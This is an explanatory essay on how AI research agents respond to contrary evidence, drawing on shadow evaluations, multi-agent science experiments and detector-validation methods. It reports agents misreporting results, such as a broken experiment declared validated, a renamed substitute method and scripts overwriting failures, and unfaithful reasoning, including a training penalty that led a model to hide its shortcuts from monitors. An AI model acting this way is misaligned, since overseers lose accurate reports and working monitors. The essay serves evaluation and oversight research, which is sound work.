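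This case is coded as ad hoc rescue, and few others are as clear. The philosophers' criteria support that code. The agent's excuse fails Popper's rule and Schindler's test. It also fails Lakatos's requirement of confirmed new content and Worrall's requirement that it explain a result the agent had not already seen.

### Two six-day research projects

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and one of the paper's authors reviews the result as if for a leading conference. The two main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 for model usage, a separate GPU budget, and 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24. It could check its time and spending at any time and delegate work to subagents. One subagent was given only the finished PDF and reviewed it like a conference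 referee. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The researchers suggested no approach to either question. They repaired a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline, and asked for clearer writing at the end.

One question was about *personas*, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves, such as being cheerful or cautious. The agent had to test whether changes to the model's weights could control these traits separately, and whether changing a trait affected some behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

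The other question concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions about tabular data from labelled examples in their input, without further training. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new, unlabelled data. The detector had to use some feature of these models that ordinary models lack.

#### The persona run

The agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It tried one method, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. Its intended claim was that traits transfer to untrained behaviours, but it dropped that claim after an early test found no effect. It then replicated the null result on several Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.

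The reviewing subagent gave the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran stronger experiments in response. Later the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. It declared the paper finished while still grading it below "weak accept". During the extension it tested a new method for nine hours on three processors, and the method failed. The agent recorded the failure and stopped, having spent $1,130 of its $3,000.

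#### The detector run

The agent quickly rejected its six approaches and committed to a negative-results paper 40 hours ahead of its own schedule. Its first draft went through ten rounds of review and revision. A replication on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It stopped with 3.5 hours left. After the extension, it submitted a final draft with two hours left and 59% of its model budget unspent.

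#### The experts' scores

David Africa reviewed the persona paper and Viet Nguyen the detector paper.

| Criterion | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the paper, and each had already answered the question in his own way, so they may have been harsher than a blind reviewer. Before the runs, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

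### Ambitious hypotheses and small tests

Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and tested it on small or artificial data. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these weak tests therefore eliminated the most interesting ideas first, leaving the agents with the least interesting ones.

The persona agent's early null result counts against transfer only if its training data were strong enough to produce transfer. Africa doubted that they were. The agent had used small training sets that it wrote by hand or generated with the model, and Africa thought these were largely why it failed to produce the harmful behaviours it looked for, reward hacking and emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful material starts to behave badly in many other situations. Both behaviours are hard to produce even on purpose.

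To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent gave transfer a 50% chance of being real, and the data had a 30% chance of revealing it if it was. The null result should then have lowered the probability of transfer to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. With a 90% chance of revealing it, the probability would have fallen to 9%. Repeating the experiment on larger models does little to close the gap between 41% and 9%, because every repetition uses the same kind of training data. The agent could have closed it by first showing that its method produced emergent misalignment from data already known to cause it.

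The agent abandoned the hypothesis prematurely because of the early test. It may have been right about transfer, but giving up at that point was still a mistake. Africa considered it a significant finding that a model could adopt a style reminiscent of emergent misalignment without the harmful behaviour.

In the detector run, each of the six approaches rested on a specific claim that a particular signal inside the model would reveal harmful shifts. The agent seems to have been right to drop these claims, since Nguyen knew from experience that signals of this kind do not work and wrote that the paper confirmed it. The agent also dropped the broader hypothesis that *some* internal signal would work, and argued for the opposite.

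Six failures are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. If a fraction q of all plausible signals worked, and the agent picked six at random and tested each one perfectly, all six would fail with probability (1 − q)⁶. This probability is below 5% only when q is above 39%, so six failures are compatible with a third of all signals working. The agent's actual tests were even less informative, because they relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

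Part of the agent's negative claim can be established without an experiment. If the inputs look the same as before and only the correct answers have changed, an unlabelled batch contains no information about the change. No such argument covers shifts in the inputs themselves, where the agent's only evidence was its six failures. The verdict on the broader hypothesis is again premature abandonment.

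After seeing pilot agents commit themselves too early, Kirgis and colleagues barred later agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a critic subagent judged their exploration sufficient. The critic approved the persona agent's exploration at the first request and the detector agent's at the third. An overseer who sets a minimum exploration period should not let the agent's own subagent waive it.

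### Caveats in response to bad reviews

The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. In the review scores that Kirgis and colleagues published, the persona drafts received 3, 4, 4 and 4 out of 10, and all ten detector drafts received 4. The agents mostly answered basic objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, until they could describe the paper as "honest".

Narrowing of this kind becomes a rescue if the headline stays the same. Nguyen praised the detector paper for documenting its limitations, sometimes to excess, yet its introduction still listed the claim that internal signals cannot help as a main contribution. In its own final review, the agent objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish" the conclusion, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. The narrowing was dishonest because the agent kept the headline and put its doubts elsewhere,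 even though it hid nothing.

The persona paper is harder to judge. It concentrated on five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa wrote that the traits looked hand-picked and that the results did not extend when the agent tried ten. The agent's own reviewer called the five "the friendliest possible case". Choosing these five narrows the claim either way. If the agent chose them before measuring anything, the paper describes a limited but legitimate test. If it chose them because they gave clean results, the boundary comes from the data it is supposed to explain, as in the earlier example of data sets that a method happened to win on. The released log records when the agent settled on the five, so it should show which happened.

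The agents also gave too much weight to favourable reviews. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting every draft it reviewed. Both agents cited these recommendations in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much less positive.

This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were good judges, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. The agents had better reason to act on the specific objections than on the scores, since they could have tested many of the objections with their remaining budget.

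### Why neither agent started again

The agents made small changes: they reran experiments and added checks when a reviewer asked for them. But neither abandoned its whole approach and started over, even after repeated rejections. They could have done so by giving a subagent a context with no information about the failed work, and they regularly used subagents for other jobs.

By Lakatos's standard, the ten detector drafts form a degenerating series, because the revisions added qualifications but no confirmed predictions. Persisting with a failing approach can be reasonable if the agent says the approach is failing, so not restarting is not a fault in itself. The agent could have reported the question as unresolved, but the task discouraged this by requiring a paper and offering no way to decline. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the agent towards a paper about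 negative results.

They repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. That agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying different hypotheses, so little was left when the agent scaled one up. Its experiments were again too small and its result again negative, though it registered its hypotheses in advance and found a data set with a real shift. The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Claude alone caused the problems, but it is only one run on one question.

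#### The dispute over the cause

The researchers disagree about why the agents got stuck. The paper calls the problem a lack of creative problem solving, and lists other candidates:

- *epistemic lock-in*, an inability to leave a belief or approach once the agent has adopted it
- *myopia*, attention only to the next step
- *functional fixedness*, seeing only the usual use of an idea or tool

Some coauthors instead blame faulty reasoning and logic. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describe the main split as between a lack of creativity and lock-in. They also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could influence how they conduct such research.

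To distinguish lock-in from a lack of creativity, an overseer could give a fresh agent all the failed results but none of the drafts or plans. If the fresh agent proposed a promising new approach, the original agent was probably locked in. If it also failed to propose one, lack of creativity would be the better explanation.

The scaffold bug accidentally approximated this experiment by forcing 14 resets in the detector run and five in the persona run. After each reset, the agent lost much of its context and resumed from its project files, but it kept the same approach. This is weak evidence against the idea that the long conversation had kept the agent from changing course. However, the agent never had a fresh start, because the files contained its old plan and drafts.

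The verdicts are the same whether the agent was stubborn or had run out of ideas, because a claim that stays in the headline after its evidence has failed is unsupported in either case.

#### No significant reward hacking

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed. They found no sign that either main agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper look stronger. Instead, both agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and gave them up for negative ones. Seven of the eleven collaborators who reported their expectations had expected p-hacking or selective reporting.

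Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking. The paper's definition of reward hacking excludes this behavior, because it requires the agent to deceive the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported claim. Narrowing and premature abandonment don't require deception, so a search for reward hacking will miss them. Africa's complaint that the results came from "post hoc choices" is also compatible with the finding, because an agent can choose its analysis after seeing the data and still describe everything it did truthfully.

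### Contrary results that the agents handled well

The persona agent's comparison with the rival method is a good example of revision. Its method changed the model's weights, whereas *activation steering* changes the signals inside the model as it runs. According to Africa's review, the final paper concedes that changing the weights works no better when both methods have the same capacity. The agent had therefore presumably claimed that changing the weights works better, and the comparison overturned that claim. The agent ran a fair test that could refute its headline claim, and accepted the result when it did. It also dropped a new method it tried during the extension, after the method failed decisively in a nine-hour test.

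By the time of the surprising replication, the detector agent's core hypothesis was that internal signals do not help. The replication contradicted this, and the agent responded with a patch, the suspicion that the statistics were wrong. The patch was legitimate because it implied that a check would find a specific mistake, and the check found it.

An agent that checks the statistics only when a result contradicts its hypothesis will find more of the errors that hurt the hypothesis than of those that help it. The full log would show how often this agent checked results that agreed with its negative finding, but this run's logs are unpublished. If it hardly ever did, the correction would still be right, but the paper's other numbers would deserve less trust.

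### Four attempts to write a paper with minimal scaffolding

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take an AI-generated idea to a finished paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the output. Claude Code, running on two Claude models from 2025, wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research. The account is useful because it quotes the agents directly, though newer models have since replaced all the ones it used.

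#### The library that always got the blame

In the first attempt, agents had to learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The coding model repeatedly tried and failed to install an old, unmaintained Hanabi library. The researchers told it to use a different library. When an unrelated error then occurred, the model attributed the error to the new library and switched back to the old one.

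This run is a case of ad hoc rescue, although the core claim was about software rather than a scientific hypothesis. The claim was that the old library was the right one, and the patch was that the errors came from replacing it. An independent consequence of the patch was that restoring the old library should make the errors go away. The model kept the patch even though the old library had already failed repeatedly, which contradicted that consequence.

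The attempt never properly tested the question about cooperation. The code was, by its own description, a quick "skeleton" of the plan, and the researchers ended the attempt at the coding stage.

#### A new method under the old name

The second attempt combined a planner that searches through a tree of possible actions with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, in this case with some randomness. The idea was to train them together so that the planner would learn to avoid rare disasters.

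Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with a standard *actor-critic* method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It said that this preserved the project's "core" idea of joint training. The program kept the name "Stochastic-DTS" (DTS stands for differentiable tree search).

This substitution resembles monster-barring in Lakatos's dialogue about polyhedra, because the name stayed the same while its meaning changed. It also weakened the core hypothesis from a claim about tree search to one about training two components together, so the verdict is "narrowing". The slow training was evidence that the plan needed too much compute, not that tree search plans badly, so the agent could have reported that the experiment was not feasible. The evaluation agent noticed the substitution, called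 the name a misnomer, and asked for the change to be documented.

The replacement method then ran on FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses ice without falling into a hole. The agent had predicted that the new method would have fewer disasters than the baseline, but both had a disaster rate of 0.0. The evaluation agent attributed this to the game being too easy.

This excuse seems as convenient as the chemistry agent's, but it is supported by a reason that does not depend on the hypothesis: no method can fail less often than a baseline that never fails. The excuse also implies that a harder game would produce some failures that the new method could reduce, but nobody tested this. The agents did not claim success, though. They concluded in the evaluation that the experiment had not meaningfully tested the hypothesis, and they recommended a harder game in the revision step. The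 patch is legitimate and has theoretical support, but no successful test. Even a clear win on FrozenLake would have revealed nothing about tree search, because the program no longer included it.

#### "Hypothesis successfully validated!"

World models often learn by reconstructing each image pixel by pixel. In the third attempt, the model instead had to reconstruct a separate vision-language model's representation of the image. The baseline was Dreamer, an established system that Claude Code rewrote from scratch.

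The rewritten baseline received dummy rewards of zero instead of the real ones, so part of it had nothing to learn from. It scored about 95% below published results. Another coding error stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the network it was meant to train. The new system matched this broken baseline, and the agent reported that it had validated its hypothesis.

The agent made no patch because it never treated anything as a problem. It had signs that the experiment was broken, such as a prediction error of exactly zero, but did not use them, so the verdict is evidence non-uptake. The evaluation agent later concluded that the experiment had failed to create the conditions for a valid test.

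That correction depended on evidence beyond the agent's summary. Trehan and Chopra found that evaluators often missed obvious failures when they relied on the coding agent's reports. They recommend giving evaluators the raw logs and the original data.

#### From a failed detector to a study of its failure

The fourth attempt was to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The hypothesis was that a jailbreak creates a conflict inside the model, which makes repeated answers to the same prompt differ widely in meaning. *Semantic entropy* measures this spread.

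The original plan predicted that semantic entropy would beat a simple consistency measure at detecting jailbreaks by at least 0.1. The score was the probability that a detector rates a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. The prediction failed, and the revision agent changed the project from promoting the semantic entropy detector to explaining why it did not work.

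The new plan dropped the core hypothesis, so this is revision. Its seven hypotheses differ in how much support they could gain. One was that the semantic entropy detector would do worse than simple baselines on the benchmark where it had just failed. By Worrall's rule, the earlier failure cannot support that hypothesis, because the failure helped suggest it. Riskier hypotheses were that the failure would carry over to a second benchmark, that the detector would do worse on a larger model with stronger safety training, and that more than 80% of the missed jailbreaks would show a "consistency confound", in which a well-trained model gives nearly the same refusal every time and the detector treats that consistency as a sign of safety.

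The final paper reports that the detector missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts, and that the confound accounts for 73% to 97% of those misses. If the paper kept the same definition, the lower end is below the 80% the agent had predicted. The abstract presents the original hypothesis as the starting point and then reports its failure, so it avoids HARKing. It also limits the conclusion to "this SE variant", which is appropriate because the agents had used a modified form of semantic entropy.

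People deserve some of the credit. The evaluation agent missed degenerate output until the researchers stepped in, and the first automated draft understated the paper's limitations. Humans also ended most of the failed experiments before the revision agent could respond, so the other three attempts give little evidence of what the agents would have done on their own.

### Open corrections in a society of agents

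*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a much larger experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues at the research platform alphaXiv and other institutions. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing the studies, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result.

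Maier describes one correction in detail. The agents had founded a journal, and the agent editing it began reading the code behind submissions as well as their text. It found three papers whose code did not do what the text described. In one, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and within two minutes another agent checked its own submission and discovered that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

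This run counts as an unusually good revision, because the agent questioned a result that favoured it. It withdrew the paper when it could have kept it and added a caveat about possible contamination. Withdrawing was also better than claiming that the method does not work. Both percentages fit a test of 48 questions, with 44 correct before the correction and 31 after. If guessing would get half of them right, a score at least as far from half as 31 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. On those assumptions, the corrected result is weak evidence for an effect.

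Many agents in the society made that mistake. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. The detector agent's inference from six failures to a general impossibility therefore looks like a common error. Other agents missed faults in their own equipment. In one group of results, an apparent "collapse" in self-improvement consisted of thousands of error messages from an overloaded service. An agent that is too reluctant to suspect its tools can be as wrong as one that blames them whenever a prediction fails.

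#### Testing an objection instead of adding a caveat

Another agent in the society turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Tests of criticisms labelled major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. An agent that answers a major objection with a caveat may therefore be skipping a test that its main conclusion has about an even chance of failing.

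Referees who saw only the text often failed to recognise that a draft had been corrected. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though those versions disclosed the limitation. This may partly explain why the detector agent's drafts received the same score ten times. The agent's reviewer also saw only the text, and might have repeated an objection after the agent had dealt with it. The experts' rejections are better evidence than the repeated scores that the underlying problems remained.

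#### When the correction costs something

The first laboratory's agents had some incentive to be candid, because negative results earned as much credit as positive ones. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a self-refutation in a different society of agents. Challengers pressed an agent's claim until its own side refuted it, and the agent's human principal, Lei Zhenbing, gave up a stake that depended on the claim. This loss makes the revision more convincing. However, Lei also founded the project, and so benefits when the system appears to correct itself. The data and a script for recalculating the result are public, so others can check whether the evidence justified the refutation.

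### The verdicts

The sixteen episodes include four patches, which the table compares on the procedure's last three questions.

| Patch | What else it implies | Did the agent test that? | Is there a reason to believe it, apart from the core hypothesis? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator has errors (chemistry log) | It miscounts hydrogens in known compounds | No | Not for a doubled count | Ad hoc |
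| The new library causes the errors (Hanabi) | They stop when the old library returns | The old library kept failing | No | Ad hoc |
| The statistics contain a mistake (detector run) | A check will find it | Yes, and it did | Not needed, because the patch passed its test | Legitimate |
| The game is too easy (tree search) | Methods will differ on a harder game | No | Yes, a baseline that never fails leaves no room for improvement | Legitimate but untested |

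The final table counts all the verdicts, including the run described earlier in which an agent wrongly blamed the gene G008.

| Verdict | Number | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc patch | 2 | Chemistry log; Hanabi library |
| Legitimate patch | 2 | Statistical error in the detector run; FrozenLake too easy |
| Narrowing | 3 | Five traits in the persona paper; caveats in the detector paper; tree search replaced under the same name |
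| Evidence non-uptake | 2 | Broken Dreamer baseline; G008 |
| Premature abandonment | 2 | Transfer of traits; detectors that use internal signals |
| Revision | 5 | Persona agent's comparison with activation steering; its failed new method; jailbreak detector; leaked benchmark answers; *How a Prediction Dies* |

These cases were selected, so the counts cannot be used to estimate rates. For example, finding five revisions and two ad hoc patches does not show that agents revise their hypotheses more often than they rescue them. Ríos-García and colleagues chose the chemistry log to illustrate a breakdown in reasoning, and Trehan and Chopra set out to describe what went wrong. Maier picked the most instructive episode from twelve weeks of work by hundreds of agents. The episodes are also not independent, since seven of the sixteen come from the two runs by Kirgis and colleagues.

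## Finding the errors in the detector

Someone who applies the decision procedure by hand to a few episodes can defend each verdict, but an overseer who automates it for thousands of patches needs to know how often it labels a sound patch ad hoc and how often it misses an ad hoc one. Measuring those error rates requires a set of patches whose correct labels are known.

### What researchers have validated so far

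Nobody appears to have published such a test for ad hocness. The experts who checked Ríos-García and colleagues' graphs judged whether a step was really a test or a hypothesis, not whether an excuse had any support. Shi and colleagues could compare only their reward-hacking score with outside rulings. Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol records changes of hypothesis but does not evaluate them.

The human-coded label closest to ad hoc rescue comes from *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), a study of agents that write lessons for themselves after failing a task. Three hired annotators compared the lessons with the logs of the failed attempts. One of their labels covers lessons that blame the wrong cause or give an explanation that the log and the environment don't support. That label would fit many ad hoc patches, but it would also fit an honest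 misdiagnosis that the agent could easily have tested.

Other work has labelled stubbornness in agents. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a documented rule with its own and defended it through repeated submissions. Some of these may be rescues, although an agent can defend a rule without offering any patch. In another 21, the agent never fixed a violation that its own check had printed, which is evidence non-uptake. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, uses a term closer to rescue, "plausible false attribution", for explaining away bad evidence with a plausible story, but it reports this as an observed failure, not a tested category.

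### Building a test set

The usual way to get trustworthy labels is *blind double coding*. Two subject experts code the same patches without seeing each other's codes, the detector's output or the model's name.

Raw agreement between them can be misleading when ad hoc patches are rare. Suppose each expert calls 10 of 100 patches ad hoc, and only five of those are the same. They still agree on 90 patches, because both call 85 of them legitimate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

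κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so κ = 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If each expert had called half the patches ad hoc, κ would have been 0.80 with the same 90% agreement. A low κ usually means that the instructions are unclear, and scoring a detector against labels that experts cannot reproduce is of little use.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend refining the instructions on one set of logs and checking the labels against those of human coders on another. The overseer should freeze the detector before the check. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* froze the program that read its agents' answers, and counted unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Logs that the detector fails to read also need their own count, or they will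 be recorded as logs without a rescue.

#### Planted patches

Real logs may contain too few clear cases, so the overseer can plant some. The planted set should include patches that are ad hoc but happen to be true, and patches that are legitimate but false. The chemistry case can supply all four combinations:

| | The patch is true | The patch is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The agent writes that simulations can have errors and tests nothing. The overseer has planted a bug that doubles methyl counts | The agent gives the same excuse, but the simulator works |
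| Legitimate | The agent blames the simulator, tests it on a known compound and finds the same miscount | The agent cites a manual that warns of a miscount, but the installed version no longer has the bug |

A detector that had learned only to recognise false patches would classify the top-right and bottom-left cases correctly and the other two incorrectly. It would also have wrongly flagged Le Verrier's 1859 proposal of Vulcan as ad hoc.

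The overseer can write a patch into a log, which makes the label certain, but the patch may differ in style from the rest of the log. Alternatively, the overseer can plant a fault in the agent's tools and let the agent respond. The agent then writes the text itself, but experts have to label it. A test set with both kinds would show whether the detector relies on style.

### Why half the flags can be false

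Suppose 10% of patches are ad hoc, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of the ad hoc patches and 90% of the legitimate ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 100 are ad hoc, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 900 legitimate ones, which is another 90. Half of its 180 flags are therefore false.

A second test with the same accuracy can then be run on the 180 flagged patches. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it flags 81 of the 90 ad hoc patches and 9 of the 90 legitimate ones, so 90% of the patches flagged by both tests are ad hoc. However, requiring both flags raises the number of missed ad hoc patches from 10 to 19.

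The gain from a second test depends on how independent its errors are from the first test's. The same model reading the same log with a new prompt will probably repeat many of its mistakes. If it repeats half of the first test's false alarms, 45 legitimate patches stay flagged alongside the 81 ad hoc ones, and only 64% of the remaining flags are correct. Replaying the run with altered evidence is a better second test because it measures under what conditions the agent produces the excuse, not how the excuse reads. Running the experiment that the patch implies is also worthwhile, but it tests whether the patch is true, and an ad hoc patch can turn out to be true.

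The reward-hacking score of Shi and colleagues shows the same effect in real data. PostTrainBench's auditors found cheating in 11 runs, about 12% of the total. The score flagged 23 runs, including ten of those 11, so more than half its flags fell on runs in which the auditors had found no cheating. Some of those flags may be correct under a broader definition of cheating. The auditors looked for test items in the training data and for forbidden models, while the score also counts offences such as picking a random seed by its result. Unless a detector and the labels used to check it share a definition, it is impossible to tell whether a disputed flag is a false alarm or reflects a different view of what counts as cheating.

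#### How many legitimate patches to include

When ad hoc patches are rare, the reliability of a flag depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and a small test set gives only an imprecise estimate of that rate. If the detector flags 5 of 50 legitimate patches, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 4% to 21%. If 10% of all patches are ad hoc and the detector catches 90% of them, the share of flags that are correct could then be anywhere from 32% to 70%. If the detector instead flags 50 of 500 legitimate patches, the range for that share narrows to 44% to 57%.

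Once both rates are known, an overseer can correct the total even without knowing which flags are false:

share ad hoc = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the detector flags 18% of patches, and the correction (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) recovers the true rate of 10%. An overseer comparing agents should use the corrected figure, and should measure the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each agent, because patches from an agent that writes tersely may be harder to classify.

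#### What to do with a flag

Kirgis and colleagues point out that whether false alarms or missed cases matter more depends on the purpose of the analysis. In a search for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, false alarms are tolerable because a person can check each one quickly. Estimating how a behaviour affects success requires controlling both kinds of error. Checking an alleged rescue takes much longer than confirming that a database is gone, so each false alarm in rescue detection wastes more of the reviewer's time.

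False positives can also do damage if the flag goes straight back to the agent. In *Agon*, the component that revised the work followed criticism without verifying it. An agent like that would abandon a sound patch whenever the detector wrongly flagged it. In the example, it would abandon sound patches as often as ad hoc ones. A flag should therefore trigger a test of the patch, which a sound patch can pass.

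### What a finished paper hides

A detector also needs enough material to work from. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much a reviewer misses by seeing only the paper. It examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact.

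The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not rely on ones they might remember from training. In it, a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. In some runs the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its twenty runs. It had sometimes used smaller or invented data sets instead of the full ones, and its papers did not always disclose this. It had not trained on the test data.

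In another experiment, The AI Scientist v2 chose among five candidate projects that the researchers had ranked by performance. When they reversed only the test scores, the system picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time. It had never picked that candidate before the change. A reader would need the log to see all five candidates, because the final paper would present only the winner.

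Luo and colleagues then asked a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect the faults. For each fault they used 200 cases, half of them faulty, and they planted faults by hand where natural ones were scarce. The last row of the table shows what their overall rates would imply if 10% of cases were faulty.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty cases flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
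| Sound cases flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct flags if 10% of cases are faulty | 11% | 22% |

With the paper alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash did little better than chance. Adding logs and code improved its detection of all four faults, especially data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Part of that gain may come from how the leaks were planted. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and the logs, so the paper may have contained no sign of the leak. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can detect a fault from the paper alone if the paper contains no sign of it.

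If faults were as rare as in the example, only 22% of the flags from a detector with 74% accuracy on a balanced test would be correct. Rescue may also be harder to detect than these faults, because a coder has to find an excuse and judge how well it is supported.

Code matters because an experiment's description can be technically accurate but still misleading. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that an agent may replace a resource-intensive component with a lookup rule that already contains the answer. It may also test a method at too small a scale for the claimed advantage to appear, then declare the hypothesis false. The settings in the code would help reveal this second fault, which is premature abandonment.

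#### Logs can also clear an agent

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed and at those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two model judges read the logs, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions, database errors and official answers that broke the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

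An agent that had blamed the benchmark for its failures would have been right surprisingly often. Coders can't tell a correct complaint about a broken tool from an excuse by reading the agent's messages alone, so they also need the task's instructions and the state of its environment.

Kirgis and colleagues also consider the objection that models used to read logs would themselves need evaluating. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is convincing for questions such as whether the agent ran a test after writing its patch, but less so for what else the patch implies, since models did poorly when Gogleva and colleagues asked them to work out what rival causes predicted. An overseer could give the first kind of question to a model and the second to an expert.

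*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* describes missing evidence as "a negative space", made up of the experiments that would have refuted a claim but that nobody ran or published. A complete log can show that the agent never tested its patch, but it doesn't show which test was available, so the reader has to know that.

### Written reasoning and actual reasons

An excuse usually appears in the agent's written reasoning. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and they have good evidence that it often isn't faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews ways to measure faithfulness. One is to make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a single reasoning step and see whether its answer changes. Another is to compare the text with activity inside the model.

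These measures need validation too. Some researchers have begun testing them on expert-labelled reasoning, or on tasks where the output shows which intermediate calculations must have taken place. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that detection based on such metrics fails when models are wrong, which is when a rescue detector would need it most.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows two ways reasoning can mislead. Its models had to stay faithful to a source document, and some sources took an opposing position. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts on those sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The reasoning would look responsible to a monitor, although the model had replaced its task with a different one. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned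 departing from it. More reassuringly, when a model reasoned explicitly towards being faithful to the source, its output was almost always faithful.

A detector that reads reasoning can assess an argument like Claude's because it includes a stated reason. In a case like GPT-4o's, which has none, the detector must compare the task with the output. Future logs may contain even less reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

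A verdict that a patch is ad hoc still holds when the agent's stated reasoning is unfaithful, because the verdict does not depend on the agent's motive. But unfaithful reasoning weakens any conclusion about why the agent kept its hypothesis. If the chemistry agent submitted the ester because it had no better candidate, then after being taught more about simulators it would still submit the ester and give a different excuse.

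### Training an agent against the detector

Penalising agents every time a working detector flags them could make ad hoc rescues harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

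Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

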